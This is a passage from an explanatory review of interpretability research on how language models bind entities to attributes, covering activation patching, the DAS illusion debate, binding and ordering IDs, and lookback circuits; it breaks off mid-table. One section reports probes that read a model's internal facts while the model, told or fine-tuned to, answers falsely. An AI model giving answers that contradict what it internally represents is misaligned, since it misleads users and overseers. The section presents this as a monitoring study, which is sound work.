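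The effect of a patch is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of the other answer. With natural logarithms, an effect of 4 means the patch multiplied those odds by about 55. For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the effect at the best position in the sentence, then averaged over layers.

They also adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. The control version replaces the answers "himself" and "themselves" with the unrelated words "dog" and "give". A method that succeeds on the control version is forcing an output instead of finding one the model already computes. Selectivity is again the real result minus the control result. The table gives the results for Pythia-6.9b, the largest model tested. Its last two columns average the three reflexive tasks, and its last row shows the results of replacing the whole vector instead of a single direction.

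| Method | Effect, all tasks | Selectivity, all tasks | Effect, reflexives | Selectivity, reflexives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 | 4.36 | 2.67 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 | 3.68 | 4.30 |
| Difference in means | 2.91 | 2.85 | 2.16 | 2.50 |
| k-means | 1.87 | 1.54 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
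| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Whole vector | 4.20 | 4.36 | 4.40 | 5.06 |

DAS had the largest average effect in every Pythia model, but the linear probe was more selective in models with at least 160 million parameters. DAS is the only method that uses the model's outputs during training, and Arora and colleagues conclude that this explains much of its advantage. DAS even produced effects in an untrained Pythia model, where no mechanism could exist.

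The last row supports the same conclusion. Averaged over all tasks, changing one trained direction had more than twice the effect of replacing the whole vector, so DAS pushed the answer further than any real activation did. On reflexives, the two effects are almost equal. A single direction therefore seems to carry most of the number information that determines the reflexive. The probe's direction, which was found without training on the outputs, works nearly as well as the trained one.

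But this information is about grammatical number. In all three reflexive tasks, the correct antecedent is both the subject and the first noun, so a model that always matched the reflexive to the first noun would show the same effects. The score also uses the best position in each layer. In early layers, that position may be the noun itself, where patching gives little evidence of a link.

### Confounded prompts, odd activations and backups

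Changing "The king near the nurse" to "The kings near the nurse" makes the subject plural, but it also makes the two nouns differ in number. A component that detects this mismatch could look like one that tracks the subject's number. Repeating the experiment with "nurses" would expose the confound, because the nouns would then match when the subject is plural and differ when it is singular. The prompts about Mary's sister and bike have a similar problem, since a bike differs from a sister in more than its suitability for "them". Dang and colleagues therefore also used a second corruption, which keeps both people and changes "and" to "with". A component that matters under both corruptions is more likely to be involved in plural reference than to respond to sisters or bikes.

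Patching may also put a model in a state that no ordinary prompt produces. After a patch at "hurt", the last position might indicate a plural subject while the vector at "king" still indicates a singular one, and later attention heads can read both. Researchers reduce this risk by inserting activations from real prompts instead of zeros. This helps less when they patch along one direction, because the value along that direction comes from one prompt and the rest of the vector from another. They can check for the problem by comparing a component's output after the patch with its outputs on ordinary prompts.

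Backup components cause the opposite error, in which a component matters but patching it changes little. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others showing that some normally inactive components take over when researchers disable an earlier one. Path patching can help by holding the backups at their original values so that they can't respond. Researchers can also patch several components together. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GPT-2's task with the two names. Trained directions in single attention heads of layer 8 never produced the predicted answer, but a direction in the layer's combined attention output did in about 48% of cases. Someone who tested only single heads would have concluded that the layer did not carry the signal.

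### Can training create the effect it finds?

The most serious dispute concerns DAS itself. Makelov and colleagues argue that a direction can change the answer in exactly the intended way even though the model does not normally use it. Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output:

    (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)
    output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

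The signal passes through h₃. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃ unchanged. The patched values are (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, as if the input itself had been changed to 5.

This works because h₁ differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the output, while h₂ is always zero but would affect the output if it changed. Makelov and colleagues call h₁ causally disconnected and h₂ dormant. The patch writes half of the difference in h₁ into h₂, so it changes the output through a path that the network never uses on its own.

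Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in the layer 8 MLP, which transforms each position separately. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions are disconnected. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already found that this MLP contributes little to the task with the two names. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in the MLP's hidden values and another in the residual stream after layer 8, then removed the disconnected part of each. For the residual stream, they defined "disconnected" relative to three later heads that copy the answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name and how often it made the model choose the other one. A reduction of 100% leaves the model favoring neither name.

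| What they replaced | Reduction in preference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden values of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

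Patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect, but replacing the whole MLP activation did not shift the output as intended. Removing the disconnected part of that direction also eliminated most of its effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both tests. Signals from earlier components cannot bypass a patch at that position, so the patch is less likely to work through a false route.

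Wu and colleagues, who include several of the developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations in a trained network normally vary along disconnected directions, so a direction that describes real variation will often have a disconnected part. They support this with the toy network, where the direction of h₃ is the genuine route but its effective part is only (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly reject the direction of h₃.

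That calculation depends on the length of the vector. The patching formula assumes a length of 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here it removes it. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the test after rescaling, because a network with one output has only one effective direction. The toy network therefore can't be used to determine whether the test is sound. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's distinction between genuine and illusory directions artificial, since rotating the hidden values swaps the two.

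Wu and colleagues' reply is stronger on measurement. They point out that the MLP direction changed the chosen name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything rather than a misleading success. A percentage reduction can also exaggerate an effect. If the probability of the correct name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference would fall by about 50% with no practical effect. In GPT-2, however, the original preference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, so nearly halving the preference is a substantial change. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

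Makelov and colleagues also reported the effect for facts, such as making GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of those directions was trained on a single pair of facts. An optimizer can easily find a direction that always returns the source prompt's answer, but such a direction isn't evidence of how the model recalls facts in general. The objection applies less to the experiment with names, where the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, and that direction is hard to attribute to anything GPT-2 had learned.

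In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) report that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both that version and the reply. The two sides largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, the residual stream direction produced the predicted name in 70% of cases and the MLP direction in 4%. For reflexives, a trained direction in the residual stream would be more credible if it passed the same tests on new words and sentence structures and had no comparable effect on a control task.

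## Do models mark an entity and its attribute with a shared label?

A model reads "Anna lives in the capital city of France. Tom lives in the capital city of Thailand." To answer "Which city does Tom live in?", it has to keep Tom paired with Thailand and recall that the capital of Thailand is Bangkok. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* that models keep track of such pairs by attaching the same abstract label, a binding ID, to both members. They tested this by patching whole activations and by adding averaged differences between activations. Neither method trains a direction on the model's outputs, so the dispute over DAS does not apply to these results.

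### The hypothesis

Suppose the first pair gets the label 0 and the second gets the label 1. The activation at "Anna" then encodes Anna and 0, and the activation at "France" encodes France and 0. When a question mentions Tom, the model finds Tom's label, 1, and retrieves the attribute with the same label. Feng and Steinhardt write this with two binding functions, one for entities and one for attributes:

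    activation at entity k    = Γ_E(e, k)
    activation at attribute k = Γ_A(a, k)

Here e is the entity, a is the attribute and k is the label. According to the hypothesis, nothing else in these activations affects the answer. The activation at "France" depends on France and 0, but not on Anna. In the stronger, additive form of the hypothesis, each activation is a content vector plus a label vector:

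    Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)
    Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

An entity and its attribute share the number k, but their vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) can differ, as long as the model can match one to the other.

A model could also store the pairing more directly, by writing "Anna" into the activation at "France". Causal masking prevents it from writing "France" into the activation at "Anna", which comes earlier. But the activation at "Anna" can still hold an address that the model later associates with the country, as Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) point out in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, and a shared label would be such an address.

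### Replacing and moving activations

Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b and 100 texts per test, with names and countries that were each one token long. When Feng and Steinhardt patched a token, they replaced its residual stream vectors in every layer. For a name, they also replaced the vectors at the next token, which carried the same information. They held the activations in the rest of the text fixed. The experiments therefore show how the model stores the pairs it has read, but not how it creates the labels.

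The first test checked whether each activation can be replaced independently of its partner, a property called factorizability. For example, the activation at "Japan", from a text that begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Japan", can be inserted in place of the one at "France". If the inserted activation contains a link to Carol, Anna should be left without a country, but if it contains only Japan and the label 0, the model should place Anna in Tokyo. The results matched the second prediction. The new country became the likely answer for the first person, and the answer for the second person stayed the same. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both members of a pair, the model answered correctly about the new person and spread its probability almost evenly when asked about the old one.

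The second test was for position independence. LLaMA models use rotary position embeddings, which add position information only when an attention head compares queries with keys, so researchers can change an activation's apparent position without changing the activation itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually moved the two names past each other until they had swapped places, then did the same with the countries. Moving the names had almost no effect, whereas a full swap would have reversed the answers if the model paired each name with the nearest country.

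Moving a country to a later position gradually made it slightly more probable for both people. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias, since rotary embeddings tend to reduce attention to distant tokens. They correct for it by subtracting the median score of the first and second countries before choosing an answer. The correction does not use the right answers, so it could not have produced the pairing of people with countries.

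However, the model had computed the activation at "Anna" while Anna was still the first person in the text. A label meaning "first person mentioned" would move with the activation and produce the same result. Position independence therefore rules out a search by location when the question is asked, but the labels could still be ordering IDs, which record order of mention.

### Exchanging the labels

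The additive form makes it possible to change a label and keep the content. The label vectors themselves are unknown, but their differences can be estimated:

    Δ_E = b_E(1) − b_E(0)
        ≈ average(activation at second entity − activation at first entity)

Feng and Steinhardt estimated Δ_E by averaging over 500 samples with different names, so that the content vectors roughly cancelled out. They estimated Δ_A for attributes in the same way. Adding Δ_E to the activation at "Anna" and subtracting it from the one at "Tom" should swap the two people's labels. The table shows the labels after each change, the predicted answer for Anna, and how often the model still gave the answer that was correct in the original text.

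| Labels exchanged | Anna | Tom | France | Thailand | Predicted city for Anna | Original answer, first person | Original answer, second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Paris | 99% | 100% |
| Entities | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Bangkok | 0% | 1% |
| Attributes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Bangkok | 0% | 3% |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Paris | 97% | 99% |

A model choosing at random between two countries would be right about half the time, so scores near zero mean the answers had reversed. The last row is the most informative because the second exchange restored the original answers. If the added vectors had merely damaged the activations, changing all four should have done at least as much harm as changing two. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97% or higher.

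The model also used the altered pairs in further reasoning. In a harder version with LLaMA-65b, the question gave additional facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which color someone in the text likes. Without changes, accuracy was 73% for the first person and 79% for the second. Exchanging one set of labels reduced it to between 24% and 28%, and exchanging both sets brought it back to 71% and 77%. The low scores are close to the model's ordinary error rate, as expected if the exchange fully reversed the pairs and the model kept making its usual mistakes.

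Feng and Steinhardt also tested sentences with three terms, such as "Carol from Italy likes arts". The exchanges worked almost perfectly, but one of the three terms was the same in both sentences, so the model still had only two pairs to distinguish.

### Other tasks, other labels and other models

Feng and Steinhardt tested whether labels are specific to a task. They took texts with three people and three countries, erased the differences between the labels, and added back differences they had measured on another task. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

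| Source of the label differences | Example of the source task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same task | Anna lives in the capital city of France | 88% |
| Parallel lists | Anna and Tom live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively | 87% |
| Foods | Anna likes eating the apple | 80% |
| Colored shapes | The square is green | 71% |
| Short biographies | About Anna: a description of her work | 47% |
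| No difference added | | 30% |
| Random direction | | 31% |

The parallel lists show that an entity and its attribute can share a label even when the entity does not c-command the attribute. In "Anna lives in the capital city of France", the subject "Anna" c-commands "France". In the parallel version, "Anna" is inside the larger phrase "Anna and Tom" and c-commands neither country. Labels from the parallel sentences worked almost as well as the task's own, though the names and countries still appeared in matching order. The low score for biographies is less informative, because each biography was about a sentence long and the method was designed for attributes of one token.

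LLaMA-13b could also use labels it had not produced itself. Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between the labels of two pairs, then gave each pair a new label built by combining label differences from texts with three people. Accuracy was near 50% when the two new labels were close together and high when they were far enough apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients, which lie outside the triangle formed by the three original labels. The labels therefore behave like points in a continuous space.

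The label exchanges became more effective with model size in both families tested, Pythia and LLaMA. But larger models do not always keep more pairs apart. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's tests of Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, recall fell more than halfway to chance with only three to six pairs, and did not improve steadily with size. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that the diversity of the training data determined whether networks trained from scratch developed binding IDs.

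One task did not fit the shared-label hypothesis. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13b, a model trained to follow instructions, lettered options followed by a film review to classify. One prompt listed "C: Negative" and then "A: Positive", and another listed "A: Negative" and then "C: Positive". "Negative" came first in both, so under the hypothesis its content and label should have been identical. But copying the activations at the ends of the option lines from one prompt into the other almost completely switched the letters the model chose. The activation at the option must therefore have contained the letter itself, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Why the model used direct binding here is unclear, but the letter came immediately before the option, so the model could copy it without a label.

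For ordinary pairs, too, models use more than label matching. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters combined order of mention with word identity and a direct pointer to the entity.

### Finding the part of the activation that holds the label

When a model answers wrongly, it may have lost the pairing, or it may still have the pairing and fail to retrieve it. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that the same recall scores fit either explanation. If researchers could read the labels directly, they could check the pairing without asking the model a question.

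Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a method for doing this in Tulu-2-13b, a 40-layer model. They first looked for a binding subspace, the directions that carry label information for any pair:

1. Take a text such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore."
2. Move the labels of the two people to their midpoint, and do the same for the countries. The model can no longer tell the pairs apart.
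3. Add a small vector x to the activation at "John" and subtract it from the one at "Mary". Add y at "Spain" and subtract it at "Singapore".
4. Measure F(x, y), the probability the model gives to the correct country, averaged over questions about both people.

With no added vectors, the model guesses, so F(0, 0) should be 0.5. Changing only the people cannot help, because the countries still have the same label. Changing only the countries cannot help either. F rises only when x and y are directions that the model matches with each other. Feng and colleagues find these directions from the mixed second derivatives of F, which form a matrix (part of what mathematicians call the Hessian):

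    Hᵢⱼ = ∂²F / ∂xᵢ∂yⱼ   at x = y = 0

For example, if F were 0.5 + 0.1·x₁y₁, only H₁₁ would differ from zero, and the first direction would carry the label. A singular value decomposition, H = U S Vᵀ, ranks the matching directions by the strength of their joint effect. The first 50 of 5,120 directions were enough to swap the labels of two people.

The subspaces derived from H also worked in texts with three people, although Feng and colleagues had computed H from texts with two. Subspaces that DAS found from two-person texts exchanged the first and second labels but not the second and third.

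To measure whether two tokens belong together, Feng and colleagues compare their layer 15 activations, zₛ and zₜ, within the subspace:

    d(s, t) = zₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ zₜ

Here U and S contain only the first 50 directions and their strengths. The choice of layer follows from a two-step account of retrieval, based on a circuit analysis by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues. The model copies Tom's label from "Tom" to the question around layer 15, then uses the label to find the country around layer 30. The measure is less reliable with three people and does not clearly separate the second from the third.

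### From words to statements

A propositional probe combines this measure with simpler probes for single words. Each word probe covers one category: 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods or 14 occupations. It takes the dot product of a token's layer 20 activation with an average activation for each word in the category. It then returns the word with the highest product, or nothing if every product is below a threshold.

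Suppose the text says that Carol lives in Italy and Samuel lives in Japan. The name probe finds "Carol" and "Samuel", and the country probe finds "Italy" and "Japan". The procedure compares d(Carol, Italy) with d(Samuel, Italy) and picks the name with the higher value, here Carol. Because Italy is a country, it outputs lives in(Carol, Italy). It chooses the relation only from the attribute's category, so it would produce the same result for a sentence about Carol leaving Italy.

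Feng and colleagues built the probes from simple template sentences about two people, with six facts per text. They tested the probes on new template texts, on short stories that GPT-3.5-turbo had written from the same kind of facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. The table gives the percentage of texts with all six facts correct. The number in parentheses is the average overlap with the correct set of facts. Overlap is the number of facts in both sets divided by the number in either, so five facts right and one wrong gives 5/7, or about 0.71.

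| Text | Probes | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% (0.99) | 100% (1.00) |
| Stories | 55% (0.90) | 93% (0.98) |
| Spanish stories | 26% (0.78) | 40% (0.78) |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 98% (0.99) | 7% (0.49) |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 55% (0.90) | 4% (0.48) |
| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 24% (0.76) | 6% (0.51) |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly in Spanish | 9% (0.68) | 0% (0.00) |

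Many of the errors on stories came from the word probes. The food probe found the right set of foods in only 58% of Spanish texts. If the four word probes made errors independently, they would all succeed on about 68% of the English stories and 35% of the Spanish ones, even before their outputs were combined into facts. The binding subspace was still essential, because when Feng and colleagues replaced it with a 50-dimensional subspace from DAS, the probes got no template text entirely right.

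In the last four rows, the model was steered toward wrong answers. In three of them, the text began with the instruction "Always answer the opposite." Because the instruction came first, it could have changed every later activation, but the probes did about as well as before. In the fourth, Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts incorrectly. The model then always answered wrongly, but the probes still recovered most of the facts.

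Feng and colleagues conclude that models often represent a text correctly and then answer incorrectly. The evidence supports this when models are told to give the opposite answer, which is unsurprising because a model can hardly do that without representing the original answer. The evidence from fine-tuning is weaker. The share of Spanish texts with every fact correct fell from 26% to 9%, so the training must also have changed activations the probes depend on.

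In a third test, the text stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. The model's answers and the binding measure were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, though the binding measure was less affected. Feng and colleagues infer that gender bias influences how the model pairs people with attributes, as well as how it answers.

### Does the label extend to pronouns?

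Linking Anna to France is different from coreference, but a model could use the same labels for both. It could give "she" the label of "Anna", then give that label to whatever the text says about "her".

There is some indirect evidence that they do. One of the test stories introduces Carol and then says that "she" is fond of apples. To recover this fact, the probe must connect "apples" to "Carol", although the subject of the sentence is "she". But if a story described Carol first and Samuel afterwards, a model could connect the apples to the most recent name without working out who "she" is.

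Feng and colleagues also examined "the former" and "the latter". After sentences that placed Greg in Peru and Laura in Italy, the activations at "the former" resembled those at "Greg" within the binding subspace, and those at "the latter" resembled those at "Laura". This held whichever of the two phrases came first. The phrases corefer with the names, but order of mention alone determines which name each phrase refers to, and Feng and colleagues show the result only in plots of example sentences.

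A larger test gave a less clear result. In texts like "Anna and Tom are friends. The latter lives in Germany. The former lives in France", the probes paired both people correctly 44% of the time. Random, independent choices would give 25%, and always pairing the first name with the first country would give 0%. In most failures, the probes assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised accuracy to 76%. Feng and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains both the correct pairing and the order of the words.

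None of these tests includes a reflexive, or two possible antecedents of the same gender in different structural positions. In "The brother of the king hurt himself", the labels could separate facts about the brother from facts about the king, but the model would still have to choose which label to give to "himself".

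## Is the label an order-of-mention number?

Feng and Steinhardt's experiments left open whether a binding ID is an ordering ID, a number that records whether an entity came first, second or third in the text. If a model retrieves attributes by ordering ID, changing the number should change the answer, and adding irrelevant words to the text should make no difference.

### A direction that follows the order

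Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for an order-of-mention number in texts about boxes. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M...") and ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box Z contains the". The boxes are the entities and the contents are their attributes. Dai and colleagues collected the activation at the box's letter in the final phrase of 1,000 samples, then applied principal component analysis, which gets no information about the order of the boxes.

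In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, such as layer 8, one of these directions sorted the boxes by order of mention, regardless of their letters. Partial least squares regression, which does use the order during training, found a direction that predicted this order about equally well.

Dai and colleagues tested whether the model uses this direction by shifting the activation for the first box along it in equal steps. One step should make the model name the contents of the second box, two steps those of the third, and so on. The table shows two of their examples.

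| Steps | Text 1: expected | Text 1: answer | Text 2: expected | Text 2: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stone | stone | boot | boot |
| 2 | map | map | fan | fan |
| 3 | coat | map | crown | crown |
| 4 | string | string | guitar | guitar |
| 5 | watch | watch | bag | watch |
| 6 | meat | meat | watch | watch |

Errors can occur because each number occupies a range of values along the direction, so a step can stay in the same range or skip one. In the first text, the third step stayed in the range for "map", and the fourth skipped the range for "coat". The same pattern appeared on average across six sets of texts, five of them about people selling, moving or bringing things. After three steps, the most common answer was the fourth attribute.

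The researchers set the step size for each model, so the match between one step and one box is partly a result of tuning. Tuning cannot explain why the answers go through the list in order. A second method also avoids the arbitrary step. It measures the average difference between the first entity and the entity in position k, and adds that difference to the first entity's activation:

    s = average(B·h(k) − B·h(1))
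    h*(1) = h(1) + α Bᵀ s

Here h(k) is the activation for the entity in position k, and B keeps only its coordinates along the chosen directions. Bᵀ turns the averaged difference back into a full-length vector, and α scales that vector. This edit produced the same shift in the answers. The step edits also worked in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

### Order of mention or token position?

The second box in a list also appears later in the text, so the direction could encode token position rather than order of mention. Dai and colleagues used three kinds of altered text to distinguish the two.

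In the first test, they put filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which moves every box to a later position without changing the order. The coordinate along the direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler. However, filler at the start leaves the distances between boxes unchanged, so the direction could still measure distance from the start of the list.

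In the second alteration, Dai and colleagues inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first box. If the direction measured distance in tokens, one step from the first box should lead to an "ah". Instead, the model output the contents of the second box, as it had without the interjections.

In the third, they repeated a fixed clause such as "the PC is in Box Z" to place different boxes at the same token position. One text might have two copies of the fixed clause and then the target box, while another has one copy, a clause about another box, and then the target. The target is in the third clause both times, but it is the second distinct box in the first text and the third in the other. The direction still separated the two cases. The model therefore seems to count distinct boxes, since counting tokens or clauses would give the target the same number in both texts.

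Dai and colleagues also rewrote the lists so that no object was in any box, as in "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The apple and Box E still had closely matching positions along the ordering direction, and the correlation fell only slightly. Matching numbers therefore cannot indicate that the apple is in the box, so the model must get that information from something else, perhaps the verb.

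Dai and colleagues measured only the activations in the final phrase. Their results don't show whether the model numbers the boxes as it reads the list, or how it gets from a number to a word.

### The circuit in Llama-7B

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, traced the second of these steps in the original Llama-7B. They used the same kind of task, with seven boxes, one-token objects and random letters as box labels. The object comes before the box in the list ("The apple is in Box F") and after it in the final phrase ("Box F contains the"), so a model cannot succeed by finding the longest matching string and copying the next word.

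They found the circuit by path patching on 300 examples. For each one, they prepared a second text with different objects, letters and a different queried box, and used it to replace the signal along one path at a time. The score for a path was

    (p_patched − p_original) / p_original

where p is the probability of the correct object. A score of −0.5 means that patching the path halved that probability. Prakash and colleagues started with the attention heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards, keeping the paths with the most negative scores. After removing heads that contributed little, they had 72 heads in four groups. (Some heads act at more than one token, and the total counts them once for each.)

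| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure readers | 5 | The queried box's letter in the list | Information from that clause, of unknown content |
| Position detectors | 20 | The same letter in the final phrase | The position of the correct object |
| Position transmitters | 7 | The last token, "the" | That position, for use in the next group's queries |
| Value fetchers | 40 | The last token, "the" | The object, copied from its own token |

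The structure readers collect information at "F" in "The apple is in Box F". The position detectors bring it to the second "F", and the transmitters bring it to the last token, where it determines which earlier word the value fetchers attend to. The model therefore carries a position along this route and fetches the word "apple" only at the end.

The evidence for this comes from patching between texts that share no objects or labels. In the first, a book, a cup and a computer are in Boxes A, B and C, and the final phrase is about Box C. In the second, a document, a pot and a cross are in Boxes X, Y and Z, and the final phrase is about Box X. Patching the transmitters from the first text into the second should produce "computer" if they carry the object, and "cross", the third object in the second text, if they carry its position. "Cross" is not the right answer for either text. Patching the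 position detectors and transmitters mainly had the effect predicted for position. An optimizer had chosen which heads to patch, but the researchers tested its choice on new examples.

To measure faithfulness, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average, which removes information about the particular text. They then divided the circuit's accuracy by the whole model's. They also tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B. Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

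| Model | Further training | Whole model | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The fine-tuned models therefore kept a working version of the circuit, in which the same groups of heads passed on the same kinds of information. Patching the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to theirs, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from the last step.

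The circuits were not identical, though. When Prakash and colleagues searched for a circuit directly in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads in each. They describe these larger circuits as approximately containing the original one, but each included only 54 of the original's 72 heads. The original circuit is also incomplete in Llama-7B itself. Without the value fetchers, the circuit got nothing right, but the whole model still got 19% right, so other heads must contribute, possibly as backups.

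To test whether the position in this circuit is an ordering ID, Prakash and colleagues altered the text that supplied the patch and checked whether the transmitters still led the model to the predicted object. They did so in 35% of cases with random text at the start and 38% with extra words between an object and its box, compared with 16% for a deliberately wrong prediction. The first two rates are modest, but they show that the signal persists when token positions change. When an eighth box was added at the start, the score fell to 25% for a prediction that ignored the extra box, as it should if the model counts boxes.

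One result does not fit a pure count. Changing the relevant clause to "the wheel is not in Box G" reduced the score to 18%, although the order of the boxes stayed the same. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the model counts the pairs and also tracks how each object relates to its box. That would supply the information missing from the ordering number in the texts where the apple was in no box.

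### Addresses, pointers and payloads

The Llama-7B circuit shows a position directing attention to a word, but the structure readers at the start of the route remain unexplained. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) give a fuller account for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, proposing a mechanism they call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of reference information, such as an ordering ID. One copy, the address, goes to an earlier token that also holds the payload, the information the model will need. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head fetches the payload.

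In attention, the pointer shapes the query, the address shapes the key, and the value contains the payload. The pointer and address match when the query and key have a high dot product, and the two copies need not be identical vectors. This scheme suits a left-to-right model, which processes the story before the question is available. The model can store addresses during the story and construct the pointer when the question arrives.

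The stories have two characters. In one, Bob grabs a bottle and fills it with beer, and then Carla grabs a cup and fills it with coffee. Neither can see what the other does. The model has to answer questions such as "What does Carla believe the cup contains?", or say "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing. According to Prakash and colleagues, this happens as follows:

1. The model numbers the characters, containers and drinks separately. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
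2. It copies Carla's and the cup's numbers to the token "coffee", where they form an address. The payload beside them is coffee's own number, "second drink".
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so the model copies their numbers to the last token as a pointer.
4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and attention fetches "second drink". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Second drink" then serves as a new pointer. It matches coffee's number, and attention fetches the word "coffee". This is the answer lookback.

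If the question were about Carla and the bottle, the pointer would combine "second character" with "first container". No drink has that address, and the right answer is "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues tested the steps on 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model answered correctly. In the first experiment, the original answer was "coffee". A second story introduced Carla and her cup first and used different drinks, so its answer was "tea". They took the vector at the last token of the second story and inserted it at the last token of the first. The model answered "beer" when they did this in layers 34 to 52, and "tea" when they did it after layer 56.

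"Tea" is easy to explain, because by then the vector contains the answer itself. "Beer" is stronger evidence because it is the wrong answer to the first story and doesn't occur in the second. The patch must have supplied something like "first drink", which the model then used to retrieve "beer" from the first story.

Prakash and colleagues next exchanged the addresses. They reversed the order of the two sentences about Bob and Carla, which swapped the order-of-mention numbers of "beer" and "coffee". They then inserted each word's vector from that version at the same word in the original. In layers 33 to 38, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer".

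They also patched the characters and containers, to change the numbers before the model copied them. In layers 20 to 34, this changed the answer, but only when they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new numbers reached both the address and the pointer, which still matched, so the model mostly kept its original answer. We would not expect this difference if the patch simply damaged the activations.

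A sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions" adds another lookback. Prakash and colleagues took vectors from a story in which one character could see the other and inserted them into a story in which that character could not. Patching the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they patched both places together. This is what should happen if the model compares an address in one place with a pointer in the other, because changing only one creates a mismatch. Prakash and colleagues think the payload in this case includes the number of the character being watched, but they could not determine this from their two-character stories.

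These stories don't establish that the label is a count, because with two characters, two containers and two drinks, any label with two values would work as well. "Second" could equally mean "most recent". The lists of seven boxes are better evidence for an ordinal code. The findings also come from models that can already do the task. When the stories had no visibility sentences, Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95% of the questions correctly, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered only 35%. Prakash and colleagues report similar mechanisms in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which also did well.

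### A grid of entities and relations

A single number is not enough when each person has several attributes. If a text gives the birthplaces and current homes of Sean and Jose, "second person" does not distinguish the city where Jose was born from the city where he lives. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, propose that the model uses two numbers, one for the entity and one for the relation. Each combination is a cell in a grid:

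| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
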